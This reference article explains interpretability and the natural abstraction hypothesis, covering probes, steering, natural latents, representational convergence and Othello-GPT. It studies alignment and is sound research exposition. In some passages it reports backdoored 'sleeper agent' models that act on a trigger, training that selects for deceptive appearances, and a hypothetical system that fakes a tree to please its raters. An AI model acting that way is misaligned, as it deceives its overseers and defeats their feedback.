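# When several things inside a neural network match one human concept

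## What counts as a match between a human concept and part of a network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure adjusts the network's millions or billions of internal parameters until its outputs fit a large body of examples, so nobody writes the rules for the individual steps. The engineers know the training data and can observe the network's behaviour, but they know much less about how it computes its outputs.

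Interpretability is the field that studies the computation inside neural networks. Much of the work involves looking for the part of a network that corresponds to something people have a word for, such as a dog in a picture, the mood of a film review, or the truth of a statement. If engineers could find the part of a language model (a network that predicts and produces text) that holds its estimate of whether a statement is true, they could read that estimate directly and rely less on the model's output.

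Such searches often find more than one match. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a structure found for a concept may be one of many that the network has for it. Sometimes these structures hold the same information, which is harmless for most purposes. In other cases they hold different information that coincides on every example anyone has checked, and the engineers' choice of structure can then matter a great deal.

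### The tools

While a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called the layer's **activation** for that input. For example, the twentieth layer of a language model might produce a list of 4,000 numbers for the sentence "Paris is in France" and a slightly different list for "Paris is in Spain".

A list of *n* numbers is also a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and a **direction** is a fixed vector *v* in that space. Multiplying an activation *a* by *v* entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score, *v · a*, for how far the activation lies along the direction. For example, in a toy network with two numbers per layer, true statements might have the average activation (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction (2, 0). A typical true statement scores 6 and a typical false one 2, and a new statement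 with the activation (2.5, 4) scores 5, which is closer to the true ones. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes this method and a second one, which takes the differences within matched pairs of inputs and finds the line along which those differences vary most. The two methods can produce different directions from the same pairs, so a single concept can have more than one candidate direction.

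A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property of the input. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and its weights are a direction. For instance, researchers could train a probe on the activations from a thousand film reviews to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. If the probe succeeds, the information is available at that layer, but the network may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Linear probes can read parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, with more than 97 per cent accuracy, but when other researchers removed the information such probes use, BERT's performance at predicting words hardly changed.

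A **circuit** is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers have isolated and believe carries out one task. For example, a circuit for comparing numbers would be a handful of components that are enough to reproduce the network's answers about which of two numbers is larger.

An **intervention** changes an activation or a component during a run so that researchers can see the effect on the output. The simplest kind, steering, replaces an activation *a* with *a + αv*, where *v* is a direction and *α* sets the strength. For example, researchers have subtracted a model's average activation on requests it answers from its average activation on requests it refuses. Adding the resulting direction makes the model refuse more often. The opposite operation removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction *w*, by replacing *a* with *a − (a · w / ‖w‖²) w*.

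Interventions give stronger evidence than probes because they show influence on the output. They do not show that the direction or circuit is the only one with that influence, though researchers tend to write as if they did. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. One common pattern was to find a circuit for a task and then call it "the" circuit. The figure is rough because it comes from a pilot study, and because Joshi and colleagues read causal meanings into verbs such as "encodes" that some writers use loosely.

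### Concepts as functions, and agreement as the test

To ask whether a part of a network matches a concept, one needs a definition of a concept that a machine can check. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a concept as a function *c* that takes an input and returns the probability that the concept applies. In the simplest version it returns 1 or 0. "Dog" is then the function that gives 1 for pictures with a dog in them and 0 for all others. An internal variable *f*, such as the score along a direction with a cut-off, is also a function from inputs to 1 or 0. On a set *D* of inputs, the agreement between them is

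agreement(*f*, *c*; *D*) = (number of inputs *x* in *D* with *f(x)* = *c(x)*) / (size of *D*).

A **candidate match** is any internal variable, direction or circuit that agrees exactly or nearly with a human concept on the cases examined. Yan and colleagues start from a given unit and look for the concept that agrees with it most. Selection by best fit to labels reverses this procedure, starting from a concept and picking the internal variable that agrees with it most.

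Whether a unit appears to match a concept depends on how agreement is measured. In one simulation, a concept applies to one input in a thousand, and a unit is active on 5 per cent of inputs, including nine tenths of those where the concept applies. Plain agreement, the share of inputs on which the unit is active exactly when the concept applies or inactive when it doesn't, is about 95 per cent, but a unit that was never active would score 99.9. A stricter measure divides the number of inputs where the unit is active and the concept applies by the number where at least one of these is true, and it gives the unit under 2 per cent. Plain agreement works well enough for a concept such as truth, where researchers can supply as many false statements as true ones.

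Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for calling part of a model a representation of a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering it must change the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. A candidate match only has to meet the first condition. This looser definition is more useful here because requiring a causal role is one of the rules researchers have proposed for choosing among candidates, and that rule needs its own justification.

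### An illustration with 1,000 statements

The function definition obscures the difference between the concept people intend and the labels they supply. Suppose people label 1,000 statements as true or false and get 20 wrong. The mistakes are common misconceptions, so the labels record exactly what people believe. Suppose also that the network contains two variables. One is its own estimate of the facts, which is right on all 1,000 statements. The other tracks what people believe, which is useful to a network that predicts human writing.

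| Statements, and who labels them | Agreement of the belief-tracking variable | Agreement of the network's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, people's labels | 1,000 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 |
| The 980 that people got right | 980 of 980 | 980 of 980 |
| The 20 that people got wrong, people's labels | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The 20 that people got wrong, corrected labels | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

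The researchers want the variable for truth, but choosing the variable that best fits the labels gives them the one for belief, because it reproduces the labellers' mistakes and the more accurate variable does not. A cautious researcher might remove every statement that looks contentious. If that removes all 20 mistakes, both variables match all 980 remaining labels, so the labels can't be used to choose between them.

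More data of the same kind does not help identify the right variable. The analysis by Yan and colleagues implies that, with 95 per cent confidence, agreement measured on 1,000 randomly drawn inputs lies within 4.3 percentage points of its true value, and on 100,000 inputs within 0.43 points. The larger sample measures the two-point gap more precisely, but the gap still favours the wrong variable.

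A **disagreement case**, an input on which two candidates give different answers, does help to tell them apart if its label does not repeat the common mistake. Such cases can be easy to find. A fact-checker who re-examined 150 of the 1,000 statements, drawn at random, would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20. But the fact-checker has to correct the original labellers' mistakes. An atlas is enough for misconceptions about geography, but nobody can supply the corrected labels in the table's last row for questions that no person can check.

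The example also depends on the mistakes being systematic. If the 20 wrong labels had been random errors, a variable that tracks what people generally believe would have missed them too, and the two variables would have tied from the start. Systematic errors are worse than random ones because a network can learn their pattern and so come to contain a variable that fits the faulty labels perfectly.

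### Copies, rivals and parts

Candidate matches for one concept can be related to one another as copies, rivals or parts. These terms are this reference's own and are not standard in the field.

Copies carry the same content. They are likely in transformers, the type of network that includes nearly all current language models, because each layer adds its results to a running total that passes to the next layer. Information written early can therefore remain readable much later. Anyone who only wants to read the information can use whichever copy gives the clearest signal, but switching it off requires finding all the copies. Barez and colleagues note that when researchers erase a property from an activation and the behaviour stays the same, they cannot conclude that the network ignores the property, because a redundant representation or another pathway may have preserved the behaviour.

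Rivals have different content but agree on the cases examined, as the two variables in the illustration do. In research on AI alignment, a reporting system that relied on one of these variables would be called a direct translator, which answers from what the network represents about the world. A system that relied on the other would be called a human simulator, which answers as a person shown the same evidence would. Freiesleben cites a simpler example, an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In a collection where every wolf and no husky stands in snow, "wolf" and "snow" pick out the same images, and a picture of a husky in snow would separate them.

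A high score can do little to rule out other interpretations of a direction, as an experiment recounted by Barez and colleagues shows. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that followed a hidden harmful policy when its prompt contained a trigger, such as the year 2024. They built a direction from pairs of prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. Given one triggered and one untriggered input, the triggered one scored higher along this direction more than 99 per cent of the time. They attributed this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The direction works as a warning device, but the result is weak evidence that it represents danger, because a direction for "the trigger is present" would have scored just as well on that test.

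Telling rivals apart requires cases where they disagree, and further agreement on ordinary cases adds little. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about variation in the data. If mood and topic always change together in a collection of texts, no method that relies on that collection can distinguish them. Interventions alone do not settle the matter either, because a network may use its estimate of the facts for one purpose and its model of human opinion for another, so that changing either alters the output. *Probing the Probes* (2025) points to a further problem, confirmation bias among people who train a probe for a named concept and then assume that the probe has captured it.

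Parts cover only some uses of a concept. For example, a direction might detect negative reviews that complain about the acting but miss those that complain about the price. According to Joshi and colleagues, this can happen when a concept occupies several dimensions of the activation space. Probes trained on different data will then find different directions, each a valid but incomplete view of the concept. Researchers can combine the parts, or use a single part and claim only that it matches the uses it covers, but it is a mistake to treat one part as the only correct match.

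Telling copies, parts and rivals apart also takes evidence. Two candidates that have matched on every input tested may be copies, or they may be rivals that would differ on an input nobody has tried yet. A candidate that fails in a new domain may be a part or a rival, and how it fails is a clue. A part tends to give weak or haphazard scores outside its range, whereas a rival still gives clear scores that fit some other concept.

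### The older form of the problem

Philosophers faced this difficulty long before anyone probed neural networks. W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that a foreign word for rabbits could equally well refer to stages in a rabbit's life or to undetached rabbit parts. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, summarises the claim as saying that the choice has no significant effect on which sentences come out true. This is called the inscrutability of reference. Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem is closer to the case of the 20 disputed statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a mental state that is usually caused by dogs but sometimes by a fox in poor light. Either the state means "dog" and the fox produced an error, or it means "dog or fox" and there was no error. The record of what caused the state fits both readings.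 Similarly, one could call the belief-tracking variable a truth variable with 20 errors or a belief variable with none. According to the encyclopedia, there is no agreed solution. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the argument to neural networks and look for help in how the rest of the system uses a state. This is a reason to take interventions seriously even where they cannot decide the question alone.

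### Two questions for every case

Matching a human concept to part of a network raises the questions of which candidate matches exist in the network and what rule would select the one people intend. Both questions apply to a thought experiment about a guarded diamond as much as to measurements on language models, and progress on one may not help with the other. For instance, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different learning systems come to use the same high-level summaries of the world, bears mainly on which candidates to expect. If it is true, a network that models the world well is likely to contain a variable close to what people mean by "tree". The same network may also contain a variable for what people call a tree, and someone still has to choose between them.

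## Trees and human values: what convergence between minds would fix

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, asked in *Alignment By Default* (2020) whether AI systems might end up pursuing human values even if developers only scaled up existing methods. He thought this was possible but unlikely. He was fairly confident that a trained network would contain something close to human values, but much less confident that further training would make the network rely on that part rather than on something similar.

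### Trees in a perfect simulation

Wentworth begins with a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything those people do, so their values must be in it somewhere. But an engineer who wanted to make those values the goal of another system would find only the positions and movements of molecules. The engineer would need a rule, which Wentworth calls the embedding, for getting from molecules to values. An accurate simulation does not supply that rule, so he concludes that predictive power alone is not enough to define human values.

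The argument works just as well for trees. A molecular simulation of a forest contains every tree but has no variable for "tree". But in many neural networks trained only for prediction, a single neuron, or a direction in the activations of a few neurons, responds to trees. Wentworth notes that this happens across a range of architectures and datasets, so it isn't peculiar to one design.

His explanation is that "tree" summarises the information about a tree that matters far away from it. An observer across a field can detect the tree's height but not the exact position of a molecule in its bark, because the random motion of the air in between obscures the molecule's effect. A simulation that tracks every molecule does not need such a summary, but a network with limited capacity can use it to predict distant things without keeping all the detail. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction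 if it captures all the information relevant to anything far away and does not depend much on what counts as far.

Wentworth treats "human" as a natural abstraction and values as one component of it, much as a branching pattern is one component of a tree. Human values look hard to summarise because evolution produced them as a jumble of heuristics, but he argues that trees are a biological jumble too, and "tree" is still a good summary. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of predictive systems ends up with a simple embedding of human values. Even then, he doubts that researchers would recognise it, because nobody knows what sort of mathematical object to look for.

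### The process that collected the data

Suppose the embedding exists, and developers train the system further on some record of what people want, such as ratings of its behaviour. Any such record is a proxy, because it reflects the raters' mistakes and the way the developers asked the questions as well as human values. Wentworth himself names the process that collected the data as a rival to human values. A variable that models this process fits the ratings at least as well as a variable for human values, and a system that pursued that variable would aim at whatever earns high ratings.

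Wentworth hopes that a network which already has a simple embedding of human values will use it, because that is easier than modelling the raters in detail, and noisy data might not reward the extra work. The data would have to be good enough to favour values over other candidates, but too poor for the network to learn the details of how it was collected. He concedes that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

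A rough calculation shows how the window could close. Take the earlier illustration, in which people label 1,000 statements and get 20 wrong, and suppose that training settles on whichever explanation of the labels takes the fewest bits to write down. (Real training does not literally do this.) The network already contains the variable for the facts, so using it adds no bits, but the explanation must also list the 20 exceptions, which takes about 140 bits. An explanation based on a model of the labellers has no exceptions to list, but the network must build that model. If building it takes 1,000 bits, the explanation based on the facts is shorter. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, the exceptions take about 14,000 bits, and the explanation based on the labellers is shorter. The switch happens at about 7,000 labels, so more data of the same quality pushes training towards the wrong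 variable. If the network already contains a model of what people believe, as in the illustration, it has nothing to build and there is no window.

Wentworth gives this route a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success if the simple embedding exists. Multiplying by the 70 per cent chance that it does gives 7 to 14 per cent, in line with his figure of about 10 per cent for the whole path in the short term. He halves that for the long term. All these numbers are his own guesses. He thinks the most likely cause of failure is deception in a broad sense. When developers try many training schemes and keep the systems that seem to behave well, they select for the appearance of good behaviour.

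### Natural latents

The idea of "relevant far away" was informal in 2020. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize it mathematically in *Natural Latents* and use it to ask when one agent can be sure its concepts translate into another agent's.

Take two parts of the world, *X₁* and *X₂*, such as two separate chunks of a gas in a container. A latent variable Λ is a quantity that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Λ is a **natural latent** over *X₁* and *X₂* if it meets two conditions:

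- Mediation: given Λ, the two parts carry no further information about each other, so *P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)*.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so *Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)* for some functions *f₁* and *f₂*.

The temperature of the gas nearly meets both conditions. You can measure it from either chunk, and apart from this shared temperature, the molecules in one chunk are almost unrelated to those in the other.

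The central theorem is that any variable *M* that satisfies mediation determines any variable *R* that satisfies redundancy. The exact case with two parts has a short proof. For any given value of *M*, *X₁* and *X₂* are independent, so *f₁(X₁)* and *f₂(X₂)* are too. But *f₁(X₁)* and *f₂(X₂)* both equal *R*, so they always equal each other. Independent quantities can only always be equal if neither varies, so *R* has a single value for each value of *M*.

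Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to *X₁* and *X₂*, and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is also redundant, it is a function of Bob's latent, whichever such latent he uses. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use either *X₁* or *X₂* as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of each part alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents over the same two parts, each latent is a function of the other.

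Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem includes error terms, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. The mediation error *ε₁* is the information that the parts share given the latent, and the redundancy error *ε₂* is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one part. The uncertainty about *R* given *M* is then at most *ε₁ + 2ε₂*. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes the more common side in each. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. Seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the more common side in the other, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

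Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one requires some quantity that each part determines with certainty and that accounts for everything the parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to use natural latents where they exist, but they offer this as an intuition. The theorem does not establish it, or that "tree" or "human values" is a natural latent over anything in particular.

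### One set of abstractions or several

The most direct objection to the hypothesis is that useful abstractions depend on who is using them. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), an online essay, argues that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. Its main example is a game in which a player moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid and flips pixels between black and white. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, and the other for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the inner square. Both have to keep their programs short. The first player would come to use "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "inner square", although they see the same board and have the same capacities. The essay adds that if the hypothesis holds only for systems with similar senses, environments,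 constraints and goals, it is close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

A defender replied in the comments that every environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. A narrow agent may use only some of them, and its goals determine which. An agent with general capabilities needs nearly all of them, because reasoning without them takes far more computation or data. People cannot see radio waves, for instance, but the concept became useful to them as their abilities grew. The defender accepted that it would count against the hypothesis if capable agents with different goals did not converge.

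This reply makes the hypothesis testable but gives up the idea that each situation has only one abstraction. A discrete set has gaps between its members, so a capable network should not contain a smooth range of variables running from "tree" to "shrub". It can still contain several distinct members of the set that agree on most cases. Similarly, in the theorem, all exact natural latents are equivalent for a given choice of *X₁* and *X₂*, but a different choice can have a different natural latent.

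Another commenter put both players on one board. The first player then has to predict the second, so it too benefits from learning "rim" and "inner square". The commenter meant this as a defence of convergence, and it is a good one. It also implies that a network that predicts people benefits from learning the categories they use, including mistaken ones.

### What the measurements show

Researchers have tested for convergence by comparing the activations of different networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, including different types of data such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then checked whether the two networks put the same items close together. If three of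 an image's ten nearest neighbours are also among its caption's ten nearest neighbours, the score for that pair is 0.3. Better language models had higher average scores. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were also more alike. Huh and colleagues suggested that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose networks have less room to differ.

Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that convergence is the default, but later studies found the evidence weaker than it looked. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) report in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. Wider layers produce higher scores by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to report the highest score. They estimated the chance level by shuffling the images and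 captions, and corrected for it. One measure, which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs, had a correlation with language ability of 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs lie close together, but not on the distances between them.

The original test of neighbour overlap used only 1,024 pairs, and in so small a collection an item's nearest neighbours are often not very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. The overlap between image and text networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap between networks working in the same medium stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. When the neighbourhood always covered 1% of the collection, the overlap between image and text networks held steady.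 The networks seem to agree on broad categories but to arrange the details within them differently. The paper also found that recent language models no longer align better with vision models as they improve on reasoning benchmarks.

These corrections are in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over all pairs of layers can remove a trend that remains when one compares fixed layers, so they regard convergence of the whole pattern as an open question. They also attribute at least part of the fall in neighbour overlap to the change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours are closer in a larger collection, which makes the test stricter.

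Shared architecture may explain some of the similarity that remains. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks, with random parameters, resembled one another more than trained networks did. The trained models converged mostly in the layers that process the input, and most strongly on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Networks can also behave similarly without having similar activations. Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, in which networks with misaligned representations still agreed functionally.

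Most of these tests use static images and captions. Networks that predict the effects of actions are closer to what Wentworth had in mind, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes that case as largely unexplored. So far, the measurements support shared broad categories, which is encouraging for "tree", but they offer much less support for truth or human values, where the rival candidates differ only in fine detail.

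### What shared content leaves open

One could use convergence to choose among candidate matches by preferring the variable that many independently trained networks share. This rule would discard variables that appear in only one training run, but it would do little else, even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is entirely correct.

One reason is that the theorem determines a latent's content but not how it is encoded. Temperature in Celsius and temperature in Fahrenheit are equivalent latents, and so is any scrambled code that assigns a different symbol to each temperature. The theorem guarantees that one latent is a function of another, but that function may not be simple or easy to find. Bob's latent could be the position and velocity of every molecule in both chunks of gas. That satisfies mediation, so it determines Alice's natural latent, but Bob would then be like the engineer whose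 perfect simulation contains trees that the engineer cannot locate. The theorem also does not determine which layer of a network holds a latent, whether the latent lies along a direction, or which of several copies to use.

Similarity scores have the same limitation. They depend on inner products between activations, which stay the same when all of a layer's activations are rotated, even though every direction changes. Two networks can therefore have identical neighbourhoods without sharing any direction. Even within one network, different feature dictionaries (large sets of directions learned without labels) can contain different directions. Landau and Keren make the philosophical version of this point against Huh and colleagues, arguing that evidence that two systems organise their inputs alike does not establish what any state in either system represents. *The Representational Alignment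 Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align, but objects that the statistical model of reality in the platonic hypothesis is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge on it.

The other reason is that the theorem applies only once someone has chosen *X₁* and *X₂*. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. The choice matters most when the things a network predicts include people and their opinions.

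### The human category of trees

*Some thoughts on human abstractions* (leogao, 2023) develops this difficulty. Suppose a network predicts what a camera will record, and the scene includes a person sorting objects into trees and other things. A good enough fake can fool the person's sorting procedure, so to predict the person, the network needs a model of that procedure, including its mistakes. But the person is trying to identify actual trees, which one might define as whatever the person would count as trees after studying biology for long enough. The person's judgment may never settle, and even if it does, this definition is less useful for predicting what the person will do today.

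leogao imagines a very capable system in which most of the circuitry produces the system's best guess about the world, in terms that people might find alien, and a separate part works with humanlike concepts and serves only to predict humans. A researcher who searched this system for "tree" would get an excellent match from the humanlike part. It is the part on which a human simulator would draw. Asking the system in plain language for actual trees does not help, because the system's interpretation of the request then has to pick out the right variable, and the same choice comes up again.

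leogao says that a sizeable share of his remaining hope rests on the possibility that some abstractions are so universal that "actually a tree" is also useful to the part of the system that models the world. Given good enough supervision, it might then be easier for training to use that variable than to use the model of human judgement. This repeats Wentworth's argument about which is easier to use, and it has the same weakness. leogao also expects the system's own concepts to drift further from human ones as it becomes more capable.

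Commenters on the post raised two further objections. One suggested that the fallible human concept may be good enough for an honest system that helps people build its successor and does not pursue any goal too hard. leogao found that plausible, but said his concern was with far more capable systems. Another expected that a model trained on live human feedback, for example by being asked to cut down a tree, would have to learn how human concepts correspond to real things. leogao answered that the system could cut down the tree and replace it with a papier-mâché one. The person giving the feedback would be satisfied, so the feedback would still favour the concept that a fake can satisfy.

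leogao also discusses an argument, which he credits to the researcher Collin Burns, that the truth must be fairly simple to specify. A list of correct answers to questions beyond human knowledge, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, would separate what is true from what people think is true, and such a list need not be long. leogao accepts this but doubts that it helps in practice, because a short description can conceal an enormous computation. Nor can anyone write out the list today.

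### Bats, and what people believe about them

leogao's argument is informal, but it can be tested against the conditions for a natural latent. The example that follows is this reference's own and does not come from the literature on natural abstractions.

Bats can see, but many people believe they are blind. Here the fact *F* is whether bats can see, and the belief *B* is what most people think about it. A learner starts out knowing neither, gives even odds to each answer, and expects common beliefs on such matters to be right 80 per cent of the time. It can read texts, each of which has a 90 per cent chance of repeating the common belief. It can also watch bats react to a light, and each bat's reaction has a 90 per cent chance of indicating the fact. The texts are independent of one another given *B*, as are the bats' reactions given *F*. The learner gets 25 texts or 25 bats at a time.

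Each cell of the table gives the mediation error followed by the redundancy error, in bits. A natural latent has both close to zero.

| *X₁* and *X₂* | Errors for the belief *B* | Errors for the fact *F* |
|---|---|---|
| Two batches of texts | 0 and less than 0.000001 | 0.72 and 0.72 |
| Two groups of bats | 0.72 and 0.72 | 0 and less than 0.000001 |
| One batch of texts and one group of bats | 0 and 0.72 | 0 and 0.72 |

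Across the texts, the belief is a natural latent. Either batch reveals it with near certainty, and it accounts for everything the batches have in common. The fact meets neither condition. Someone who knew only the fact would still be unsure what people think, and one batch would still help them predict the other. The figure of 0.72 bits is the uncertainty left about one of the two variables once the other is known. Across the bats, the fact is the natural latent and the belief meets neither condition.

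The assumption that texts share nothing but the belief is unrealistic, since writers copy one another and hold many beliefs in common. Without that assumption, the belief may no longer satisfy mediation by itself, but it still satisfies redundancy. By the central theorem, any variable that does account for what the texts have in common must then determine the belief. Every network that fully accounts for the similarity between two libraries will therefore contain the belief that bats are blind, in some encoding. The libraries may also contain reports of experiments on bats, and the fact about bats' sight can be a natural latent across those reports. A network trained on all of this can be expected to contain both variables, as can other networks trained on similar material, so convergence between networks does not help to choose between the two.

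The last row covers the case where we would most want help. A person who calls bats "blind" is connected both to the animals and to what other people say about them. Neither variable is a natural latent over that mixed pair, and the two fail by the same amount.

Anyone who wants the variable for the fact must therefore specify that the question is about bats, not texts about bats. That is easy for bats, but not when every available observation has already passed through human judgement, because then only the first row of the table applies and the variable for the belief is the better match. Human values may be harder still. The people who hold the values also produce the evidence about them, so it is not obvious what would take the place of the bats.

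## Board squares in a network that plays Othello

In the board game Othello, the moves played so far determine what is on every square, so researchers can check claims about a network's representation of the board against the actual position. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move misses a turn.

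Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers, and each activation is a list of 512 numbers. The training data were 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves, with one symbol for each of the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc. The data did not describe the colours, rules or board. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games do not explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

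### Reading and editing the board

The legal moves in Othello depend on where the discs are, so a network that predicts legal moves well may be computing the state of the board. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares at every layer. A non-linear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, was wrong on only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. On an untrained network, both kinds were wrong on at least a quarter of squares.

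A non-linear probe can do some of the computing itself, so its success does not prove that the network uses a representation of the board. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output indicated that one chosen disc had changed colour, and then let the network predict the next move. They compared the network's top *N* predictions with the *N* moves that are legal on the edited board, and counted both the legal moves missing from the predictions and the illegal moves among them as errors.

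Over 1,000 positions, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors with edited activations, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Every illegal move in the top *N* displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at most 6 per cent of the edited positions had any. The predictions also followed the rules on another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, which the network had therefore never encountered in training. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

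### Mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially non-linear. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a neuron that did not fit this conclusion. On odd moves it seemed to detect a white disc on one square and a black disc on another, and on even moves the same pattern with the colours swapped. The neuron was tracking which player owned the discs.

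Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. At the best layer, these probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. In the same tests, linear probes trained on the black and white labels reached 75 per cent, and non-linear probes trained on those labels reached 98.7 per cent.

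The new directions also made editing simpler. To change the owner of a disc, Nanda and colleagues added one vector to the activation at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the non-linear method and 2.72 for no edit. When they erased a disc instead, the averages were 0.02, 0.11 and 2.73.

Nanda explains the relative labels by the symmetry of the game. The network predicts moves for both players, and black's legal moves become white's if every disc changes colour. With relative labels, the same computation works for both players. Some of the network's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the list of moves, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. This is evidence that the network itself computes with the relative labels.

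### Two successive moves

Each square has a letter for its row and a number for its column. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White replies with E6, which traps the disc on E5 and turns it white.

| Square | After black plays C5 (white to move) | After white plays E6 (black to move) |
|---|---|---|
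| C5 | black, theirs | black, mine |
| E5 | black, theirs | white, theirs |
| E4 | white, mine | white, theirs |

The disc on C5 stays black, but its relative label changes because it is now the other player's turn. The disc on E5 changes colour but keeps its relative label.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one scheme into the other. Let *c* be 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square. Let *t* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The relative label, with 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", is then

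*r = t · c*, and equally *c = t · r*.

The multiplication explains why the linear probes for colour failed. Suppose the score along some direction equals *r* for the square C5. When that square holds a black disc, the score is 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is, so it averages about zero over a whole game. For a white disc the signs are reversed, and the average is again about zero. A linear probe therefore cannot recover the colour unless the network also stores the product *t · r* along its own direction.

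The linear probes could recover which squares were filled, since those are the four starting squares and the ones already played. About 34 of the 64 squares are filled on average over a game. A probe that identified the filled squares but guessed their colours at random would be right on about 73 per cent of all squares. Linear probes for colour scored about 73 per cent on the untrained network and between 75 and 80 per cent on the trained one. Nanda conjectures that the non-linear probe did better by reading *r* and *t* separately and combining them.

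### Which variable is "black"?

The direction for "mine" is a poor match for "black" by the agreement test, because it gives the right colour only when black is to move. The non-linear probe's output is an excellent match, but the network may never compute it.

Editing the network's activations does not show which of the two schemes it uses. In the position after black plays C5, white can legally play C4, C6 or E6. Suppose researchers edit the activations so that the disc on E5 counts as white. Because it is white's turn, changing black to white is the same as changing "theirs" to "mine". The network should stop predicting E6 and start predicting B5 and C3. The two methods of editing had nearly equal error rates, as one would expect if both altered the same information.

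The interventions show that the network uses this information to predict moves. This is strong evidence because the rules of Othello give the right answer for every edit. But it does not show that the network finds legal moves only by using the board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often determines the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board becomes readable. The evidence that the network itself represents squares as "mine" and "theirs" comes from the simpler probe and from the behaviour of the neurons and attention heads.

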